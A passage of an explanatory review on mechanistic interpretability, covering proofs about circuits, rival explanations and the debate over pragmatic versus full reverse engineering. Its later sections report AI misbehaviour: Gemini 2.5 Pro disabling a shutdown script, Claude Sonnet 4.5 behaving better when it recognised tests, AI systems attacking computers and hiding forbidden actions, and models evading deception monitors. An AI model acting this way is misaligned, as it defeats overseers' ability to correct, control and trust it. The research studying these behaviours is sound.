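| The same, without a trick for adding terms that vary together | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row requires checking only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the sequence and one other. If the model is right on every such input built from a given sequence's numbers, keeping the same largest and last number, the structure of attention guarantees that it is right on the sequence too. This reduces the checking by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

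When two terms depend on the same number, bounding them separately means assuming the worst value of that number for each, even if those values differ and can't both occur. This commonly makes the overall bound looser than necessary. The trick in the last two rows avoids much of this problem by moving the shared variation into one term.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs left less of the model's behaviour unexplained. Among proofs that simplify the attention scores to a single pattern, the guarantee was generally stronger for models whose scores were closer to such a pattern. Proof length and the strength of the guarantee therefore measure different qualities of an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade simplicity and accuracy together. Neither measure is enough alone, because running the model on every input gives a perfect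 guarantee without any understanding, and a guarantee of at least 0% accuracy needs no calculation.

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models. If 100 independent errors are each 1 or −1 at random, their sum will typically be around 10 in size, but without more information about the errors, a proof has to allow for 100. When the researchers simplified several matrices in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors partly cancel, and suggest that future work may have to settle for arguments about typical errors. They also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they learned nothing qualitatively new from the proofs about a network they already understood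 well.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove the narrower claim that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's. They join the network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. Software for verifying neural networks then calculates whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set amount anywhere in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of a photograph. A similar construction checks the circuit when the values in the rest of the network are replaced with any they could take over the region, rather than only with zero or an average.

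They compared these circuits with ones that a standard search had found by testing sample images. The sampled circuits often stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input:

| Images | Sampled circuits that stayed faithful | Average parts, sampled and proven | Average time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16 and 19 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 13 and 16 | 10 minutes |
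| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 29 and 30 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 6 and 7 | 3 minutes |

All the proven circuits stayed faithful, by construction, and needed only a few more parts than the sampled ones, which took less than a second to find. The computation needed for the proofs limits the method to small image networks for now, since current verifiers can't handle leading models. The guarantee covers only the chosen regions around particular images, and it doesn't show what the neurons or filters in the circuit represent.

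Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things. Consider a network that outputs x₂ by combining six parts with XOR:

| Part | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} gives the right output because v₂ and v₃ cancel. Removing any one part breaks it, so a search that tests only single removals would stop there. But v₂ and v₃ can be removed together, because v₁ alone is enough. The researchers can guarantee that no such removable group remains if the regions they verify meet certain conditions. However, {v₂, v₄} also outputs x₂ on every input and has no removable part, although it shares no parts with {v₁}.

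## When several explanations fit the same model

In the illustrative network from the last example, the circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} have no parts in common, yet both reproduce the network's output on every input. To find out how often trained networks allow rival explanations, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to list every candidate. They call an explanation identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

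### Listing every explanation of a small network

Researchers usually work in one of two directions. Some find a circuit first and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did with indirect objects. Others write down an algorithm first and then search the network for its variables, as in Geiger and colleagues' alignment search. Méloux and colleagues tried both and accepted only perfect scores:

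- A circuit had to give the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network removed.
- An interpretation had to assign each neuron in the circuit a logic gate that was consistent with its activations and with the gates feeding it.
- An algorithm had to reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

Their first network computes A XOR B and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. Starting instead from only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to match them to the network, with some for each.

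A network that fits on a few lines can show how this happens:

h₁ = A + B and h₂ = A + B

u = ReLU((h₁ + h₂)/2) and v = ReLU((h₁ + h₂)/2 − 1)

output = u − 2v

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h₁ takes three values, but a logic gate outputs only two, so an interpreter has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes h₁ an OR gate, and one between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The same goes for h₂. The later neurons need both distinctions, so one of h₁ and h₂ must be OR and the other AND, but either assignment fits all the inputs.

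Both neurons just count the ones, as an intervention shows. Suppose we run the network with both inputs at 0 but replace h₁ with its value from a run where one input is 1. The output should be 1 if h₁ is the OR gate and 0 if it is the AND gate, but the network outputs 0.5.

The same swap occurs in one of the trained networks, where Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. In half of them, one neuron computes NAND (not both) and another computes NOR (neither), and in the other half the two neurons swap roles. Many of the remaining differences are slight. For example, two interpretations differ only in whether a later neuron computes "NAND or NOR" or simply "NAND", which are equivalent because NAND is true whenever NOR is. Counting such pairs once reduces the 24 interpretations to six, so the circuit still has more than one interpretation, but the totals exaggerate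 how much they differ.

### Whether rivals disappear in larger networks

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

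Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations that fit it, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same parts for many tasks. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a general reason to expect competing explanations. A model's answer depends on a sum of many contributions, and different sets of contributions can have the same sum, as {5} and {3, 2} do, or nearly the same sum. Even forty edges have about a trillion subsets. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, a small difference in the sum doesn't change the answer. The paper proves that faithful circuits with little overlap exist, but this doesn't show that each one is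 a mechanism the model uses.

Evidence from pretrained language models is mixed on how common rival circuits are and whether they really disagree. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found rival circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concluded that they carried out the same computation. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits from different but defensible analyses were not functionally interchangeable.

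### Clocks and pizzas

Each case so far has involved several explanations of one network. A separate question is whether two networks trained on the same task work the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others gave every position the same fixed weight.

Many of these networks placed the numbers around circles, as in Nanda and colleagues' original analysis. In the "clock" algorithm, the network then adds the two angles. In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points, so the result usually lies inside the circle. Here is how that works on a 12-hour dial:

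1. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, at 87% of the radius. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the same direction, halfway out.
2. The numbers 8 and 10 also add up to 6 on the dial, and their midpoint lies on the opposite side, towards 9.
3. All pairs with the sum 6 therefore have midpoints on a single line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, and the network gets the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

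The method fails for 0 and 6 because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. Networks reduce such errors by combining several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

The two algorithms predict different logits for an answer c, where w is the circle's frequency:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on the gap between the two numbers, so a pizza network should be more confident about some pairs than others. In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also scored networks from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that the right answer's logit depended less on the gap. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17,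 and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

They attribute the difference to what each architecture computes easily. The clock algorithm multiplies values, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. When they blended the two kinds of attention in varying proportions, networks switched from one algorithm to the other fairly abruptly, and some seemed to use a mixture. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

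For two years this was a standard example of similar networks learning different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that it is not one. They grouped neurons that share a frequency and analysed each group's values together, before the nonlinear function was applied. In both kinds of network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as the midpoints do in the pizza algorithm. This was true even of the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

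The re-examination of the released clock network is strong evidence about this stage of the computation. The two networks aren't identical, since the gap between 0.17 and 0.85 is still unexplained, but they no longer look like a clear case of two algorithms.

The answer also depends on the level of description. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, clock and pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, so at this level they do the same thing. Under the exact theorem, a number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5 must be 14. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together single out one.

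### Tests that can separate rivals

One reply to Méloux and colleagues is that the tests were too easy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example similar to Wang and colleagues' imaginary model with two identical circuits. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is A OR B. Either part alone reproduces the output, so choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie.

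Interventions can distinguish between these circuits. If we force A to 1, the real output is always 1. The circuit with only B leaves out A, so it wrongly outputs 0 when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both A and B matches the real output under both interventions.

This is the same idea as Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, and it works well when the competing explanations predict different effects. Researchers can add other requirements, such as stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will stay stable, because swapping in equivalent examples of a concept can otherwise produce a substantially different circuit.

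But Méloux and colleagues' algorithm-first search already used interventions and still found rivals. In one XOR network, 4 of the 56 formulas they tried passed perfectly. Two of these use the same neurons and differ only in whether they label each one with a gate or its opposite (NAND and OR in one formula, AND and NOR in the other), but the other two add intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, or to justify causally whatever it omits. This rule would probably eliminate many rivals, but it would also rule out nearly every published explanation of a language model, since they all leave a great deal out.

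### Accepting more than one account

Philosophers of science have long questioned whether a complex system has only one correct explanation. They usually define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to neural networks, as Kästner and Crook had done in 2024. Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms nest inside one another. A neuron firing is a simple step in an account of a brain circuit, but it also has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other.

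Williams and colleagues therefore reject the search for "one true decomposition" of a network. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Someone trying to detect deception might divide the model differently from someone studying how it generalises.

This is a good answer to the clock and pizza dispute, and probably to some of the disagreement about whether language models add with heuristics or trigonometry. It is less convincing for the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the level of description fixed, so "h₁ is OR" and "h₁ is AND" are competing claims about the same neuron.

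Méloux and colleagues also consider the more pragmatic view that rival explanations do no harm if each one lets people predict and control the model. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. The comparison holds only while the rival explanations lead to the same predictions. In the small example above, they do for all ordinary inputs, but they lead to different predictions when someone changes h₁.

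### Choosing by simplicity and other virtues

Two teams have published inconsistent explanations of the same model, a network that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, uses this case to argue that researchers need agreed reasons to prefer one explanation over another. It collects such reasons from the philosophy of science and calls them explanatory virtues.

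Simplicity is the most familiar criterion, but it has at least three versions: the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The choice affects results. An ordinary sparse autoencoder counts as simple if few features are active, which encourages ever larger dictionaries. Description length also includes the bits needed to name each active feature, about 10 in a dictionary of a thousand features and 20 in a dictionary of a million. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to this measure avoided unwanted feature splitting.

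A second virtue is being hard to vary. They define a score,

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. With logarithms in base 2, an added exception that doubles the accuracy gains one bit. If describing the exception takes three bits, the change makes the explanation worse.

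An explanation unifies several observations if it explains them together better than separate explanations could. Suppose two behaviours each fail on half of all prompts. If they are unrelated, both should fail on a quarter of prompts. An explanation that traces them to the same attention head could predict that they always fail together, so both would fail on half. *Evaluating Explanations* rates circuit research poorly on unification because most of it studies one behaviour at a time. Work on induction heads is an exception because these heads take part in many tasks.

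These criteria make it easier to state why one explanation is better, but virtues such as simplicity are weak evidence about a trained network. The schoolbook method is arguably the simplest account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, but the experiments contradict it. Méloux and colleagues similarly object to always choosing the smallest circuit. They doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity never narrowed the candidates to one.

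### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the virtues only to explanations that first meet a stricter definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require four properties:

| Property | Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The explanation concerns the neural network itself | Effects of the surrounding software, such as search tools or the way it samples words |
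| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the model | Useful fictions and rules of thumb |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output | Correlations, general laws on their own, and chains with gaps |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that an experiment could contradict | Stories that fit any result |

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate states also match the model's at each stage. Explanatory faithfulness is close to the mechanistic faithfulness that Ameisen and colleagues tested in transcoders.

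Explanatory faithfulness requires something for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "ur-explanation", an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue that each model has only one. Their view is closer to Williams and colleagues' pluralism than it seems, because they accept that the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts that person already has and on what they want to do. A single underlying mechanism could have many useful summaries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still need that mechanism in order to call a summary wrong, whereas Williams and colleagues would say that the summary serves its purpose badly.

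None of this guarantees that people could understand the ur-explanation. A model might depend on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which nobody can translate into human terms. They call the opposite view explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the view is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in a suitable class, given enough time, good explanations and tools. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think at least the weak form must be true for the field to succeed, but they present it as a conjecture without arguing that it is true, and they leave others to define the "suitable class". Even if it is true, competing explanations could all be understandable and pass the same tests.

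### When two interpretations are the same

Some competing explanations differ only in wording. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, relabelling a neuron from AND to NAND and adjusting the later gates to match would give an equivalent interpretation.

Their test for whether two networks share an algorithm uses the internal representations of variants of each network. The score is near 1 if a variant's representations are closer to its own parent network about half the time and closer to the other network the rest of the time. The score is 0 if they are always closer to its own parent.

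They calibrated this on a task with known answers, checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged only 0.01. The test seems to detect degrees of similarity, which could help in disputes like the one about clocks and pizzas. It is less useful for choosing between two accounts of a single network, because the variants depend on a decision about which parts matter.

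### From a finding to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, published in November, shift attention from finished explanations to the steps that lead to them. They propose five principles, plus a "principle 0" that applies to all the others:

| Principle | In practice |
|---|---|
| 0. Every finding depends on how one measures | Check whether a different ablation or metric changes the result |
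| 1. The unit of explanation is a hypothesis | Test whether neurons, features or whole populations explain the behaviour best |
| 2. Information can be present without being used | Change it and see whether later steps change |
| 3. A part can matter without having the proposed role | Predict which effects that role should have, and which it should not |
| 4. Knowing the roles is not the same as knowing the organisation | Disturb parts separately and together |
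| 5. Some aspects stay the same across models and conditions | Look for them, then reconsider the unit of explanation |

Their example for the fourth principle comes from neuroscience and resembles the case of A OR B. While a mouse prepares a movement, activity in both halves of a region of its motor cortex predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. They needed both experiments to show that the halves are partly redundant and that one can restore the other's activity.

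The fifth principle offers a way to deal with rival explanations. If separately trained autoencoders find different features but the same larger subspaces, Hu and colleagues would take the subspaces more seriously. But a stable result can still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

### Different verdicts on one circuit

These standards would lead to different judgments about Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, which has a full version of 26 heads and a 13-head version without the backup and negative name movers.

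| Standard | 13 heads | 26 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Fails even with random removals | Passes with random removals but fails the hardest search |
| Usefulness (Williams and colleagues) | Good enough for predicting the model's average preference | Better for predicting the effects of an ablation |
| Fewest parts | Preferred | Rejected unless the extra heads earn their place |
| Continuous causal chain (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | Fails, because it doesn't explain the MLP layers | Fails for the same reason |
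| Roles and organisation (Hu and colleagues) | Good evidence for roles, but the redundancy is missing | Good evidence for roles, with some interactions unexplained |

The fourth row applies Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition more strictly than they do. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they rate circuit explanations in general as causal-mechanistic. If an explanation may leave out something as large as the MLP layers, the definition needs a limit on how much can be omitted.

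Sun and Toneva's test would not help a researcher choose between the two versions, but its result could depend on which one they started from. The 13-head circuit treats the backup heads as irrelevant, so the test could alter them and still count the algorithm as the same, whereas with the 26-head circuit it would have to leave them unchanged.

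## Whether partial explanations are useful enough

The 13-head version of the indirect-object circuit is incomplete, but it predicts GPT-2 Small's average preference well. Whether such an explanation is worth having depends on what people want from it. They may want a true account of how the model works, a useful tool for tasks such as finding out why a model misbehaved, or assurance that the model is safe, which requires confidence about what it will not do. An explanation can meet one of these aims without meeting the others.

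### The case against full reverse engineering

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources. They compare large models to the weather and the human mind, which have huge numbers of parts with many weak connections. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, don't track single molecules. Drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences went into the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a model's decisions are any easier to explain.

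Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind has to leave things out. Such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. A short explanation will tend to omit the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which is where they expect many of the risks.

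This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but Olah never expected one. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark. The point about rare cases mainly concerns assurance. An explanation that omits them can still be true of the cases it covers, but it can't show that the model is safe in the rare ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". Their examples start with saliency maps, a form of input attribution, which barely changed in a 2020 test when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until they tried a different set of sentences. DeepMind researchers spent months explaining how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did one task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format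 changed slightly. The last example is that sparse autoencoders perform poorly as detectors.

These cases show how easily an attractive explanation can fail, though research on saliency maps isn't circuit research. Investment in the field has also been fairly small. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work in it full-time.

Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, calls a similar complaint unfair. He credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers, and reports that an attribution method helped Zeiler and Fergus find a leading image classifier in 2013. These examples refute the claim that the research has had no returns at all, but they concern making models better rather than making them safe.

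Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing circuits. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. Those results could be useful even if nobody knew how the patterns arose.

### What a clean inspection can show

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made the narrower claim that neither inspecting a model's internals nor testing its behaviour will provide highly reliable safeguards for systems much more intelligent than people, at least without a breakthrough. He had once expected interpretability to provide them. He had accepted the common argument that a deceptive model could say whatever its developers wanted to hear, but could not so easily fake its internal computation.

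His reasons include the errors in current tools, the lack of a known right answer to check their results against, and the possibility that a capable model could learn to make its computation unreadable. He is more hopeful about finding evidence of deception than about proving its absence, since someone who finds nothing can't easily tell whether the tool missed something.

Suppose 10% of models are deceptive, and an inspection catches half of those and never raises a false alarm. If a model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls only from 10% to about 5%. Passing a second, independent inspection of the same quality would lower it to about 3%. This is why Nanda wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, since even a weak check helps if it catches problems the others miss. However, the calculation requires knowing what share of deceptive models the inspection catches, and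 nobody knows that for future models.

Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. One commenter suggested running only the 99.9% that people understand. Another agreed in principle, but said that existing explanations cover at most 20–50% of the small parts of models they address. People also disagreed about what such percentages mean. The exact activation values of a sparse autoencoder's features can carry information that the features' labels leave out, and parts that make sense individually might combine in unexpected ways.

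Another commenter proposed measuring only whether deception rises or falls as each generation of models helps align the next, which would be easier than ruling it out. But this would still require a method that misses about the same share of deception in each generation, and the method would miss more if a model learned to hide its computation.

### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

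In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. His team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose starting from a "North Star", a goal that would help very capable AI systems turn out well. Because they can't yet study those systems, they choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track progress towards the goal. They try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and use complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

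Their main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions) in 0% of existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about real use, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method.

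The experiment was useful because it showed the 0% was misleading, but it did not explain most of what was happening inside the model. The DeepMind team notes that the subtracted direction might contain concepts related to misalignment, which could cause the bad behaviour directly. They doubt this happened here, but consider it important to check.

In another case, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

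*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons for doubting that complete reverse engineering is feasible. Dictionaries still have large errors, self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret, and models now work over many steps with outside tools. The paper doesn't rule out success, but proposes judging ambitious projects by what they achieve on tasks rather than by how closely a dictionary reconstructs activations.

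In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) separated the question of whether a finding is true from whether it is useful. An objective task helps researchers avoid fooling themselves about whether a finding is true, and the North Star helps them choose findings that matter. A task can also test understanding fairly directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it.

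Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a poor test but miss every lie the model tells without writing that. One commenter objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a practical goal, but thinks that too many already do.

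### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has given more attention to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

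Developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, monitors that read activations become more important.

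Lindsey also cites cases in which AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the situation influenced it. The team also hopes to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, which an investigation after the fact can't do.

These are reasons to work on something more urgent, and they don't imply that full decomposition is impossible. Anthropic still publishes the older kind of work, such as Turner and colleagues' study of every connection in a one-layer model, and Cammarata has become more optimistic about reading neurons directly. Some of the new work describes models at a higher level than circuits. For example, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look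 for the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment.

### An audit tool that describes no circuit

Natural language autoencoders are a good example of a tool that can help investigators without explaining a mechanism. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h from a single layer and writes a description z in ordinary language. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover h. Training lowers the average of

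‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The trained versions explained 60–80% of the variance, so their squared error was 20–40% of what they would get by always guessing the average activation.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The researchers therefore trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude, then discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from readable language. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

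They used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and in follow-up experiments on the same model:

| Behaviour | What the descriptions suggested | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian | The model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian | The training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers |
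| It reported the correct sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492 | It had worked out 491 before using the tool | An attribution graph showed stronger attention to the earlier answer than to the tool's result |
| Asked for an odd number, it gave an even one after a hint that even numbers earned a reward | It knew about the reward | Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering with the difference, produced more odd numbers |

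The first result had practical use because it pointed to a fault in the training data. In the second, the attribution graph gave evidence about the mechanism that the descriptions could not, so even a partial circuit was useful as an independent check.

The descriptions also seem to detect when the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and declined. Its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Because nobody can directly observe what the model believed, the researchers checked the method indirectly by making test prompts more realistic. Signs of suspicion became less common, as they had predicted. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions,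 and both were about designing evaluations.

In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with these descriptions were better at finding the cause of the misalignment than agents using baseline methods, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

But many of the individual claims in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the input text, so the error rate for claims about the model's thoughts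 is unknown. The method is a good source of hypotheses, but investigators need other evidence before accepting a description.

### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), four days after DeepMind's post. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing one value at a time. A proper debugger gives a much fuller picture and often exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao expects this to matter most when behaviour alone can't distinguish two hypotheses, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers.

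He also wants knowledge that remains useful when models change. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of model will break it, while a method that only seems to work could fail without warning.

Gao argues that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding and have already made some. The heads in the indirect-object circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. His team's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity using circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons, and these circuits pass a somewhat stricter ablation test. He admits the comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models instead of explaining an existing one. He also says every current method scores zero on the strictest tests people can think of. Gao sees this as plenty of room for measurable improvement, but it also shows how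 far away the goal is.

Researchers can test predictions from a partial circuit before they have a full explanation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment with 129 two-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompts said that the user intended harm. The researchers found that features for harm and refusal interacted to reduce some heads' attention to the correct answer. If this interaction caused the errors, weakening the refusal feature should restore the correct answers. Steering against that feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

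This is good evidence that the feature matters, but weaker evidence for the proposed attention mechanism, because suppressing refusal might also restore the answers in other ways. The sparse circuit for nested lists passed a more distinctive test when its prediction about very long lists proved correct. Partial circuits may also help people choose interventions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change the model's behaviour.

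A successful prediction still gives little assurance about untested cases. One commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is unattainable even for a single question, because it would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. The commenter added that if Gao would accept strong but uncertain arguments instead, his aim would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

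Another commenter replied that the pragmatic approach also has a limit, because developers who use a warning signal to improve a model create an incentive to hide that signal. For example, if they train ten models and release the one with the fewest signs of deception, they may pick the one whose deception their tool is worst at detecting. A deeper explanation might let them correct the cause and might be harder to evade. The commenter thought looking for one could be worthwhile even if it took ten years and a lot of AI labour.
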